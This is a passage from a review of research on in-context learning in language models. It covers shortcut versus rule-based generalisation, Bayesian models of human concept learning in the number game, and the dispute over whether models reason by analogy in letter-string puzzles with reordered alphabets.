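A shifted case is most informative when the demonstrations fit both a shortcut and the intended rule. Mueller, Webson and colleagues (2023) tested such cases in *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly*. In one task, the model had to turn statements into questions, such as "The yaks near my salamanders have amused your unicorn" into "Have the yaks near my salamanders amused your unicorn?" All eight demonstrations fitted both the shortcut of moving the first auxiliary verb and the intended rule of moving the main clause's auxiliary.

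The rules produced different questions for the test sentences. In "My zebras that have admired the newt haven't observed the peacocks", the main auxiliary is "haven't", so the question should begin "Haven't my zebras". Moving the first auxiliary, "have", gives an ungrammatical question. Most of the models did well on sentences like the demonstrations, but their accuracy on the shifted ones varied widely. Model size did not explain the differences. Models with more computer code in their pretraining did better on average, perhaps because code also has nested structure.

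Chain-of-thought demonstrations often improved accuracy on ordinary questions without helping on the shifted ones. They were more harmful on an inference test designed to catch models that rely on shared words. For example, "The waiter near the chef smiled" contains the words "the chef smiled", but does not imply that the chef smiled. On items like this, where the conclusion does not follow, reasoning steps lowered accuracy in eight of the ten models. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 64 to 58 per cent, and that of code-davinci-002, an early version of GPT-3.5, fell from 81 to 59. These models date from 2022 and 2023, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but the test design is still better than an ordinary accuracy test at showing whether a model follows a rule or uses a shortcut.

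### Copying the nearest example or combining rules

In *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a similar design tests more recent models with invented words. Each prompt assigns an ending to each of four meanings, then shows three of the four possible combinations:

```
small dap = dap-il
big trum = trum-or
one fen = fen-um
many pab = pab-nak
small one gib = gib-il-um
small many vok = vok-il-nak
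big one zud = zud-or-um
big many wug =
```

The rules give "wug-or-nak", because "-or" means big and "-nak" means many. A model that copies the endings of the closest example, "big one zud", would answer "wug-or-um". The endings change in every prompt, so a model cannot rely on a fixed meaning for any ending.

Of 17 models, six strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the one that follows the rules, and three fell in between. Pythia-12B copied, while Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller but newer model, combined the endings correctly, so size was not the deciding factor. A single account of how language models use their demonstrations would therefore be wrong for many of the models tested.

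A model can't get the correct answer by copying one whole example, but it could copy "-or" from one line and "-nak" from another. It would still have to select the pieces that match the request, much as we would expect a person applying the definitions to do.

### When more demonstrations stop helping

Adding demonstrations can make performance worse, although de Wynter's best results came with 50 to 100. Tang, Tuncel and colleagues (2025), in *The Few-shot Dilemma*, asked seven models to sort software requirements into types, giving them up to 160 examples. The requirements were real texts, unlike de Wynter's strings. On the larger two-class dataset, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and two smaller models did best with about 5 to 20 examples and then gradually got worse. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, and Mistral-7B kept improving.

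Tang and colleagues chose examples by their similarity to the query, adding the most similar first. Each added example was therefore less relevant than the last, which could account for some of the decline. *Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports a decline even when every added demonstration was of high quality and well matched to the task, so length itself can hurt performance.

The number of possible labels also matters. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of illicit online promotion, accuracy on two-class tasks improved little after 16 to 32 demonstrations, while accuracy on tasks with many classes was still rising at 128. Any learner should show this pattern, since more categories need more examples. *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting* (2026) suggests a cause specific to transformers. It hypothesizes that once the task is clear, further demonstrations add little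 and compete for attention weight.

### Reasoning models, and the missing human comparison

The four models De Wynter tested date from 2023 and 2024, and the study left out reasoning models because their built-in chain of thought cannot be switched off. Its scores therefore do not show what models of late 2026 can do. De Wynter expects reasoning models to do better but still struggle with complex tasks and shifted cases.

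In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning*, Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama (2025) tested language models on randomly generated rules that a machine with three internal states can follow. In one task, a digit after each letter shows whether the string so far obeys the rule, and the model predicts the last digit. If the rule is an even number of a's, for example, the text might begin "a0b0c0a1b1". A simple program that finds earlier occurrences of the last five symbols and predicts what usually followed them was right 93.5 per cent of the time. GPT-5 was right 83.6 per cent of the time from the examples alone, and no model exceeded 88.7 per cent.

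When the prompt explained that a three-state machine had produced the digits, GPT-5's accuracy rose to 96.7 per cent, about the same as that of an exhaustive search through all such machines. GPT-5 could evidently work out the hidden rule once the prompt specified the kind of rule. But on a second task, completing strings so that they obeyed the rule, the same kind of explanation lowered GPT-5's score from 77.9 to 66.0 per cent, while a version about rooms and portals raised it to 87.5. Gupta and colleagues tested GPT-5 on only 30 machines, but the change on the digit task is too large to be sampling error.

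Neither de Wynter nor Gupta and colleagues gave their tasks to people. A person shown 100 labelled strings of 0s and 1s without instructions might never think to count the 0s, but might do much better after a hint about what to look for.

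## People and models given the same examples

Several research groups have given people and models the same examples and compared their answers. In a game about number concepts, people generalised from a single example and the model mostly did not. In a task about coloured animals, the same ordering of examples helped both people and models. Neither result settles whether people and models learn in the same way, because a difference can come from how researchers collected the answers, and a resemblance can have different causes.

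### The number game

Suppose a hidden computer program accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest. It accepts 2 and 8. Would it also accept 5, 10 or 32? The psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum used this number game in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* (1999) to study how people form a concept from a few examples. No answer is strictly correct, because 2 and 8 are powers of two, even numbers, and numbers below 10.

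Tenenbaum asked eight people to rate how likely other numbers were to belong to the same set as the examples they saw. After the single example 16, they gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, slightly higher for those that resembled 16 in size or arithmetic. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated the powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, which fit no simple rule, their ratings fell gradually with distance from the examples. Tenenbaum showed that a single calculation could produce both of these last two patterns, even though people seemed to use a rule for the powers of two and similarity for the other set.

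The calculation starts with a list of hypotheses, each a set of numbers. Some sets follow a mathematical rule, such as the even numbers, and others are intervals, such as the numbers from 15 to 24. Each hypothesis has a prior probability, its plausibility before any examples. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the likelihood, the probability that the hypothesis would produce the examples, and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

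If the program draws its examples at random from the set $h$, which has $|h|$ members, the likelihood of $n$ examples $X$ is

$$P(X \mid h) = \begin{cases} 1/|h|^n & \text{if every example is in } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Tenenbaum calls this the size principle, because smaller sets give a higher likelihood to the examples they contain. There are six powers of two in the range (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64) and fifty even numbers. For the examples 2 and 8, the likelihoods therefore have the ratio

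$$\frac{P(2, 8 \mid \text{powers of two})}{P(2, 8 \mid \text{even numbers})} = \frac{(1/6)^2}{(1/50)^2} = \left(\frac{50}{6}\right)^2 \approx 69.4$$

If the two hypotheses were equally probable at the start, the powers-of-two hypothesis is about 69 times as probable as the even-number hypothesis after two examples, because two random draws from the even numbers would both be powers of two only 1.4 per cent of the time. The ratio is about 8 after one example and about 4,800 after four.

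The interval from 2 to 8 has seven members, so its likelihood is almost as high as that of the powers of two. The two hypotheses differ mainly in their prior probability. Tenenbaum divided the prior probability equally between the rules as a group and the intervals as a group. Since there are about 5,000 intervals and only a few dozen rules, a typical rule has a much higher prior probability than a typical interval.

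To predict whether a new number $y$ belongs, the Bayesian model adds up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain it:

$$P(y \text{ belongs} \mid X) = \sum_{h \text{ containing } y} P(h \mid X)$$

After one example, many hypotheses remain plausible and the predictions change gradually from number to number. After four examples that are all powers of two, one hypothesis has nearly all the probability, so the predictions are close to 0 or 1. The Bayesian model accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 74 per cent without the size principle and 47 per cent for a maximum-likelihood version, which uses only the smallest set that fits the examples.

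### People and o1-mini

*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, December 2025) compares people with o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. The human answers came from a public dataset by Bigelow and Piantadosi (2016). It contains 255 sets of one to four example numbers, with yes-or-no judgements from at least nine people on each number tested. Bazigaran and Sohn gave o1-mini the same sets, asked it about every number from 1 to 100, and averaged its answers over ten trials.

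After a single example, such as 43, o1-mini mostly accepted only that number. People also accepted nearby numbers and numbers that shared a mathematical property with the example, such as being a multiple of five. The difference between them shrank with more examples. With four, o1-mini's answers were about as close to the Bayesian model's as people's were.

The table shows the average distance between each set of answers and five versions of the Bayesian model. The measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

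| Version of the Bayesian model | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Baseline with fitted settings | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Only the most probable hypothesis | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The last three versions each change part of the calculation. Of these, the one without the size principle fitted people best, and the maximum-likelihood version fitted o1-mini best. Bazigaran and Sohn conclude that o1-mini generalises poorly from one example because it relies on maximum likelihood. But a maximum-likelihood learner picks the smallest set that fits the examples, and with one example that set contains only the example itself, so the learner never generalises. The good fit is therefore mostly a redescription of what o1-mini did. A model that answered "yes" only when it was certain would produce the same pattern.

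The human curves also combine different people, while o1-mini's come from repeated runs of one system. If ten people each settled on a different rule after seeing 16, their combined answers would change gradually from number to number, even if none of them had weighed several hypotheses. Averages of yes-or-no answers therefore cannot show that individuals are uncertain. Tenenbaum's participants gave graded ratings, which are better evidence of this.

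The comparison is also weak evidence about current models, because all the models tested are now old. Bazigaran and Sohn tested several models besides o1-mini, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, and found their answers even less structured. The people and the models also answered years apart and through different interfaces, although Bazigaran and Sohn tried to reproduce the original experiment closely.

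### How well the Bayesian model describes people

The version without the size principle fitted people slightly better than the baseline, which suggests that people follow the principle less strictly than Tenenbaum's calculation does. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, give a clear example from the same human data. After the examples 66 and 78, the Bayesian model gives "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" only 0.05. There are 16 multiples of 6 up to 100 and 50 even numbers, so the size principle favours "multiples of 6" by $(50/16)^2$, about 10 to 1. People mostly missed the "multiples of 6" rule or found it less convincing, and their answers fitted "even numbers" better.

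Lake and colleagues trained a small transformer to imitate the Bayesian model, then trained it further on human answers. On example sets it had not seen, the transformer's predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.81, compared with 0.66 for the Bayesian model. A language model could therefore move closer to the Bayesian model without becoming more like people. In Bazigaran and Sohn's direct comparison, which is more relevant here, people's answers were closer to the Bayesian model's than to o1-mini's.

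Before it was trained on human answers, the small transformer's predictions matched the Bayesian model's almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.997). It made these predictions from the examples in its input, with its weights frozen. The transformer architecture therefore doesn't prevent a model from generalising from one number, and o1-mini's caution more likely comes from its training or its prompt.

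Ellis (2023), in *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language*, also found that how closely a language model matches people depends on how it is used. When Ellis asked GPT-4 directly whether a number belonged with the examples, its judgements were "decidedly different from humans". Ellis then had Codex propose 50 to 100 possible concepts in English, and a separate program weighed them using Bayes' rule. With a prior fitted to human judgements, this combination predicted people's ratings closely, so Codex could evidently supply hypotheses like those people consider.

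A learner may be able to generalize from examples without a list of hypotheses. *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (Lepori, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) studied small models that, after seeing four members of a category such as birds, gave other members a higher probability. The evidence suggests that the models average the examples and strengthen the features that usually matter when words have something in common.

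### Grouped and mixed examples

People and models resemble each other most clearly in how the order of examples affects them. In an earlier psychological experiment, people learned where coloured animals belonged on a grid. The colour determined one coordinate and the animal the other, so someone who had learned that blue means column 3 and alligator means row 2 could place a blue alligator without having seen one. People studied 9 of the 25 combinations, then placed the other 16. They did better when the examples came in groups, with all the animals of one colour before all the colours of one animal, than when the same kinds of example came in random order.

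In *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 a text version of the task. Both models placed many of the unseen combinations correctly and did better with grouped examples. This is stronger evidence for a human parallel than the order effects described earlier, because psychologists had already found the same effect in people.

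When Russin and colleagues trained a small network on the task by changing its weights, it did better with mixed examples instead, because training on one group overwrote what it had learned from the other. In this respect, in-context learning was more like human learning than weight training was. Psychologists have found, however, that people learn better from mixed examples when a category has no simple rule. Russin and colleagues reproduced both effects in a single network that could learn from its context and, when that failed, by changing its weights.

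Grouping may still help people and models for different reasons. The researchers controlled the small networks' training data and found that it determined whether grouping helped. They suggest that language models acquire the advantage from human writing, which tends to keep related things together. They think the advantage in people probably also depends on features of the brain, such as a strict limit on working memory that transformers lack. These explanations could be connected, because people with limited working memory wrote the text that the models learned from.

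People learned the locations by trial and error, whereas the language models received the nine correct pairs in the prompt. When Russin and colleagues rotated the grid so that colour and animal each affected both coordinates, the models did much worse, but nobody had tested people on that version. Testing people on it would show whether the resemblance extends beyond the original task.

### An infant's error in a language model

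In a classic experiment, a researcher repeatedly hides a toy under box A, and an infant retrieves it each time. The researcher then hides the toy under box B while the infant watches, but the infant still reaches for box A. Infants typically make this "A-not-B" error between about 8 and 12 months of age. *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2024) attributes the error to weak inhibitory control, the ability to stop a habitual response.

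Han and colleagues built a version of the A-not-B task for language models from multiple-choice questions with two options. In the ordinary prompts, the correct answers to the demonstrations varied between A and B. In the A-not-B prompts, every demonstration had the answer A and the final question had the answer B. With 25 demonstrations, the accuracy of Llama3-8b fell from 36 to 6 per cent on mathematics and from 92 to 62 per cent on common-sense questions. The accuracy of the much larger Llama3-70b fell less, from 28 to 24 per cent on mathematics and from 92 to 90 per cent on common-sense questions.

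The common-sense result is more convincing than the mathematics result. On the mathematics questions, Llama3-8b started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so it had little correct knowledge to override. Qwen1.5-7b improved on mathematics with the A-not-B prompts, from 64 to 88 per cent with three demonstrations. Han and colleagues attribute this to a bias between the tokens "A" and "B". When they used other pairs of letters, repeating the same answer in the demonstrations generally lowered Qwen1.5-7b's accuracy too.

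The infant and Llama3-8b may make the same error for different reasons. The infant has reached for box A several times and found the toy there, whereas Llama3-8b has only received text in which the answer is always A. As with Liu's identical labels, that text is also evidence about the next answer. By the logic of the size principle, 25 answers of A favour "the answer is always A" over "A and B are equally likely" by $2^{25}$, or more than 33 million to 1. A learner unsure of the mathematics could therefore reasonably choose A. The infant's situation differs because it has just watched the toy go under box B.

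Han and colleagues write in the abstract of a workshop version that the greater vulnerability of small models mirrors "the developmental trajectory of human infants". But large models do not develop from small ones the way older children develop from infants. Han and colleagues also found that Llama2-70b was more vulnerable than the far smaller Llama3-8b, which had more and better training data. To show a common cause, researchers would need to find something that produces the error in infants, change its counterpart in models, and check that the error changes in the same way.

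The human control was also very small, with four mathematics students. Two answered ordinary questions and two answered the A-not-B version, and Han and colleagues scored only the last of ten questions. They report a difference of at most 2 per cent, but two people per group could produce that figure only if each completed many sets. The students probably knew how to do the mathematics, so they had less reason to rely on the pattern. People unsure of the answers would make a better comparison.

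### Equal scores, different errors

In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated two sources of error in a game with four buttons. One button shows red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the one that favours red. The game has no labelled demonstrations, but it tests how people and models use evidence they have just received.

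Forty-six people played 100 games each and won about 61 per cent, roughly the same as the best language models. A perfect player would win 67.8 per cent. Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often a perfect reasoner would win with the evidence each player had collected. The gap between that rate and 67.8 per cent came from poor choices of which buttons to press, and the gap between that rate and the player's actual win rate came from poor use of the evidence.

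People lost 1.5 percentage points through their choice of buttons and 5.8 through their use of the evidence. Models with extended reasoning lost an average of 5.1 points through their choice of buttons and 2.9 through their use of the evidence. Judging by win rates alone, people and the best models would have seemed to play alike.

### Designing a fair comparison

Guiomar and colleagues gave people and models the same instructions, which rules out one common source of false differences. Webson and colleagues' experiment with irrelevant instructions had already shown why this matters. The response format needs to match too. In the button game, the screen prevented people from pressing a covered button, but models sometimes named one in their text replies. Guiomar and colleagues therefore reported invalid choices separately and did not treat them as a difference between people and models.

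People and models also need the same opportunity to learn. For the restaurant prompt with flipped labels, researchers could show every person and model the same four comments in the same order, and allow only the answers "positive" and "negative". Each person would answer a single query, as in Webson and colleagues' experiment. They would need many people and several models, since repeated runs of one model would not show how much models differ.

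Like flipped labels, some items in the number game lead different learners to different answers. Given 66 and 78, a learner who favours the smallest set would answer differently from one who prefers familiar rules, but given 60, 80, 10 and 30, both would choose multiples of ten. Comparing errors on the items where learners differ reveals more than comparing overall scores, particularly when people and models are about equally accurate.

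Researchers can also vary how much prior knowledge helps. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models*, Wilson and Frank (2026) taught people and models the invented verb "blorked" from active sentences, then tested them on passive ones. In one version, white things blorked red things, which matches no English verb. In another, people blorked drinks, so the verb could mean something like "sipped". People extended the verb to passive sentences even when it had no plausible meaning, but the models did so only when the verb could take the meaning of a familiar one. Wilson and Frank taught the models by changing their weights, so the result does not apply directly to in-context learning. Researchers could run the same test with the active sentences in a prompt.

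## Analogy puzzles: the dispute over reasoning by analogy

Researchers who explain in-context learning by a human process often choose analogy. In their survey, Dong and colleagues call learning from analogy the key idea of in-context learning. Psychologists study analogy with puzzles in which a person sees one change and has to make the matching change to something else. In 2022 GPT-3 did better than students on a set of these puzzles, but it failed on most of them when other researchers reordered the alphabet. Researchers have since disagreed about what that failure means.

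### Relations and surface features

In Gentner's structure-mapping theory, an analogy carries over the relations between objects but not the features of individual objects. Relations between relations, especially causal ones, matter most.

Gentner and colleagues wrote stories to test this. In one, a mule called Julius thinks some pears look rotten and wants to get some to check, but can't reach them. The two candidates for the matching story are both about a girl called Cindy and some records she can't afford. In the first, Cindy thinks the records look bad and wants to buy them to find out. In the second, she wants the records and decides they are probably boring only after the disappointment. The people, objects and events are nearly the same in both Cindy stories, but only the first has the same causes as the mule's story.

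Other researchers define analogy more loosely. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) defines an analogical argument as an inference that two things that share some properties probably share another. By that definition, avoiding a mushroom because it looks like a poisonous one is an analogy, even though no system of relations carries over. A model can meet this standard much more easily than Gentner's.

### One puzzle in two alphabets

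The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised letter-string puzzles to study analogy with very little background knowledge. A simple one is:

```
a b c d -> a b c e
i j k l -> ?
```

Most people answer "i j k m". They match the last letters of the two strings, notice that "e" comes right after "d" in the alphabet, and apply the same relation by replacing "l" with "m". Someone who kept the surface feature, the final "e", would answer "i j k e". That answer also follows a valid rule, but researchers usually count only the more abstract answer as correct.

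The second puzzle has the same structure but uses a reordered alphabet:

```
Alphabet: xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse

b f z t -> b f z n
p d i c -> ?
```

In this alphabet "n" comes after "t" and "s" comes after "c", so knowing the ordinary alphabet no longer helps. The answer is "p d i s", while the literal answer would be "p d i n".

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) calls altered versions like this counterfactual tasks. Another example is addition in base 9. A model should do about as well on the altered task as on the ordinary one if its procedure is general, and worse if its procedure depends on the usual conditions.

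Each puzzle is also a small case of in-context learning, with one demonstration and one query. The researchers in this dispute call their tests "zero-shot" because the model sees no other solved puzzles first.

### GPT-3 against students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave letter-string puzzles in the ordinary alphabet to GPT-3 and 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The puzzles used six kinds of change, including replacing a letter with the next one, removing a repeated letter and sorting the letters. Harder puzzles added one or more "generalisations", such as doubling every letter in the target string or reversing its order.

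GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students'. Both did worse as the number of generalisations grew, and the same types of puzzle tended to be hard for both (a correlation of 0.7). GPT-3's accuracy fell when the puzzle was written as a full sentence, but stayed within the students' range.

The stories were harder for GPT-3, and students clearly did better. When the characters and setting differed from the original story, GPT-3's preference for the causal match was not statistically significant. This weakness matters because the stories test Gentner's idea more directly than the letter strings do. GPT-4 did better in a first trial.

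Webb and colleagues also gave GPT-3 a famous problem in which a doctor must destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. GPT-3 found this solution only when the prompt included a story about a general who sends small groups of soldiers to a fortress along separate roads. It could then match the general with the doctor and the army with the rays. Without the story in its prompt, it gave its earlier answer again. The test was informal, and the two stories had been in print together since 1980, so GPT-3's training data may have included the connection.

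Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to reason by analogy, but left open how it did so. They suggested that training might have produced mechanisms like those in people, or that GPT-3 might have a fundamentally different kind of intelligence.

### The alphabet reordered

Hodel and West (2023) objected in *Response* that GPT-3's training data may have included letter-string puzzles. They used the reordered alphabet shown above and also increased the step from one letter to two, so that "t" would become "j" instead of "n". Accuracy stayed high among 121 students at the University of Washington. GPT-3 solved fewer than 10 per cent of the puzzles for four of the six kinds of change. It still did well at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, which both use only letters already in the string.

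This experiment used only one reordered alphabet, and its main comparison changed the alphabet and the step size together. Hodel and West's check that GPT-3 could handle the changes was also lenient. It required accuracy on partly altered puzzles to be at least 30 per cent of the original level, and GPT-3 fell below that on one type of puzzle.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran a more systematic test in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*. They kept the step at one letter and made 28 alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, plus two made of symbols. They tested 136 people online and three GPT models. Across all the alphabets, people were right 75 per cent of the time, GPT-3 49 per cent, GPT-4 45 per cent and GPT-3.5 35 per cent. People did about equally well on every alphabet, while the models did worse when letters were out of place and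 much worse with symbols.

People also did better than the models on puzzles using the ordinary alphabet, contrary to the 2022 result. The models' scores were roughly similar in the two studies, but the online participants were more accurate than the UCLA students, so whether GPT-3 outperformed people depended on who took the test.

To check that the models could use the new alphabets, Lewis and Mitchell asked them for the letter before or after a given one. GPT-4 named the next letter correctly at least 99 per cent of the time and the previous letter at least 93 per cent, even for letters out of their usual place.

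### Is it a counting problem?

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that a solver has to convert letters into positions in the new alphabet, which requires precise counting, a known weakness of language models. If so, the models might be able to reason by analogy and still fail these puzzles. To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code.

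In one puzzle "q a h v" became "q a h m", and GPT-4 had to change "k w b f" in the same way. It wrote code to look up the positions of the letters, counting from zero:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | q = 12 | a = 13 | h = 14 | v = 15 |
| After | q = 12 | a = 13 | h = 14 | m = 17 |

GPT-4 identified an increase of two in the last position and applied the same step to "f", which gave the correct answer, "k w b t". Nobody had instructed it to use code or told it that positions mattered.

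GPT-4 solved 70 of 120 puzzles (58 per cent) when it could run code. Its accuracy was not significantly different from that of the 196 people tested. People also found two-letter steps harder than one-letter steps. The errors GPT-4 made with code fit the counting explanation too. It got nine of ten puzzles of one type wrong because it assumed the step was one letter instead of running code to measure it.

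In the published version, Webb and colleagues (2025) added two controls. GPT-4 without code was right 21.7 per cent of the time, and the version that could run code was right 22.5 per cent of the time when told not to, so the improvement came from running code. Chain-of-thought prompting helped, but GPT-4 still did much worse than people. They also asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the new alphabet. For distances of up to two places in either direction, it was right only 10.8 per cent of the time, worse than picking at random from the possible distances.

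Lewis and Mitchell (2024) rejected this defence in a larger study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They argued that a solver needs to know only which letter comes next, not that "b" is the sixth letter, and that GPT-4 could identify the next letter almost perfectly. They also pointed out that Hofstadter's puzzles were meant to exclude arithmetic.

The two checks on GPT-4 measure different things, so their results need not conflict. A model can name the letter after "t" by finding "t" in the list and copying what follows, but to work out the rule from "t" and "n", it has to recognise how the two letters are related. A model could be good at the first task and bad at the second, and so pass Lewis and Mitchell's check but fail the puzzles. Still, recognising that "n" comes straight after "t" is hardly arithmetic. Webb and colleagues treat this step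 as preparation for the analogy, whereas Lewis and Mitchell treat understanding what "next" means in a new alphabet as part of what the puzzle tests. More data on the same puzzles would not settle that disagreement.

### Tests that need no counting

Lewis and Mitchell's larger study also altered a puzzle that involves no alphabet. In a digit matrix, the solver fills a gap in a three-by-three grid, for example:

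```
2 3 4
3 4 5
4 5 ?
```

Webb and colleagues had always put the gap at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random position, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81 to 48 per cent, while people's rose slightly, from 72 to 77. GPT-4 could locate the gap in all nine positions of a simple grid. Difficulty with counting letters cannot explain this drop. A likelier reason is that when the gap is at the end, a model can answer by continuing the text, as it was pretrained to do.

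Replacing the digits with symbols hardly affected GPT-4, which scored 79 per cent. These puzzles left out the rules that depend on numerical order, so the solver didn't need to know the order of the symbols. The result counts against blaming the failures on tokenisation (how a model splits text into pieces) alone, though tokenisation could still matter in particular alphabets.

On the stories, GPT-4 always chose the correct answer when it came first and chose it 72 per cent of the time when it came second. People scored 78 per cent in both cases. Rewriting the correct story so that its sentences no longer resembled the original lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 86 to 72 per cent and people's from 78 to 70. With only 18 stories, the difference between the drops could be due to chance.

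People were not always robust either. When the letter strings required one generalisation, people's accuracy was only 36 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for GPT-4, and people's accuracy fell substantially with symbol alphabets. The title of the published version, *Evaluating the robustness of analogical reasoning in GPT models* (2025), refers only to GPT models, the one family tested.

### Does the gap persist?

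The most recent test with altered alphabets, reported in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2026), gives a partial answer. It compared 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models on short letter-string puzzles. Each puzzle appeared in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

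| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

Three of the four models did better than the children with the Latin alphabet, but all four did worse with symbols. The models also gave the literal answer, the equivalent of "i j k e", in 5 to 21 per cent of their responses, while people almost never did. In Gentner's terms, the models sometimes carried over the surface feature instead of the relation.

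In Stevenson and colleagues' extra tests, the models could apply a rule about repeating letters in any alphabet, but had trouble with symbols when the rule required the previous symbol or the one two places on. Some models also had corresponding trouble finding those symbols in the list at all. Claude 3.5, however, could find neighbouring letters about equally well in all three alphabets, and its accuracy on the puzzles still fell by 22 points, so trouble finding neighbours doesn't explain the whole decline. The test didn't measure whether it could recognise the relation between two given letters.

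The study appeared in April 2026, but its models date from 2024. It also limited each reply to ten tokens, so the models could not work out positions before answering. Reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, would probably lose much less accuracy, as GPT-4 did when it could use code. *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that they score 83 to 91 per cent on ordinary analogy questions, but it did not test altered alphabets. The gap is therefore well established for models that answer immediately, but these studies did not test whether reasoning models show it too.

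Studies of other kinds of transfer have had mixed results. In *Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026), people who had learned the causal structure of one environment used it as soon as they entered a new one. AI models benefited only after exploring the new environment, or not at all. In *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* (2026), people inventing ideas inspired by an unrelated object more often borrowed its appearance, while language models borrowed its structure or function. This is the opposite of what one might expect from the letter-string results. One of the researchers rated all 1,400 ideas alone, so the result needs checking, but people evidently don't always ignore surface features when they draw an analogy.

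### The same answers from different programs

If a new model solved every reordered puzzle, that would remove the argument that models succeed only on puzzles like those in their training data, but it would not show that the model maps relations the way people are thought to.

Programs that work differently can give the same answers to these puzzles. Hofstadter and Mitchell's program Copycat solves letter-string puzzles by building a description of the strings in many small, partly random steps. ACME, a program by Holyoak and Paul Thagard, instead looks for the set of correspondences that best satisfies several constraints at once. When Burns and Holyoak (1994) gave ACME only the knowledge available to Copycat, it produced the most common answers that both people and Copycat give. GPT-4 with code got many of its answers in a third way, by looking up positions in a list.

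Webb and colleagues accept that people don't solve these puzzles by running code. They argue, however, that turning an unfamiliar problem into a familiar one is a very human approach, and that GPT-4 did this without being told to. This is a reasonable point about the overall strategy, but numbering the letters turns the task into an ordinary number puzzle, so the result doesn't show that GPT-4 could find the relation in the letters themselves.

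Failures are just as hard to interpret. The review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) attributes the failures with new alphabets to problems retrieving knowledge, abstracting from it and representing it in a new way. Counting, prompt layout and short replies might also explain them. To separate these possible causes, researchers would have to supply the missing step and see whether accuracy recovers, as Webb and colleagues did with code. For example, a prompt could state that "n" is the letter after "t" and leave the model to solve the rest of the puzzle.

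### Does in-context learning depend on analogy?

Webb and colleagues end their reply by suggesting, more broadly, that in-context learning "may itself depend on analogical reasoning (or more generally, schema induction)". Schema induction means extracting the structure that several examples share. Their reason is that in-context learning depends on mechanisms that emerge during training and compare items by similarity. Their 2022 paper also noted that attention computes the similarity between pairs of vectors, as many psychological models of analogy do.

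Analogy in Gentner's sense requires mapping relations, not just finding similarity. A model that labels a restaurant comment by copying the label of the most similar demonstration meets the looser definition in *Feature Resemblance*, but it need not have mapped any relations. The suggestion that models reason by analogy is therefore close to trivial under the looser definition but a strong claim under Gentner's.

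Solving letter-string puzzles may instead depend on a more general ability to use demonstrations, since each puzzle is itself a demonstration followed by a query. Analogy also can't explain every case of in-context learning. Small models still did better than guessing when the labels in the demonstrations were random, even though random labels leave no consistent relation between input and label to apply to the query.

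The strong claim predicts that the model should choose the right relation even when the demonstration that looks most like the query follows a different one. It also predicts that, if the model extracts a schema, two demonstrations that share a rule but look different should help it more with an unfamiliar case than two that look alike. Yang and colleagues ran something close to the first test using invented word endings, and found that some models copied the nearest example while others combined the rules.

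Experiments on a model's internals could directly test whether labelling restaurant comments depends on the parts that represent the relation in letter-string puzzles. Researchers would find those parts, then disable them while the model labels comments. If the model could still label the comments, labelling would not depend on those parts. Webb and colleagues' suggestion would gain support if labelling failed while the model's other abilities remained intact.

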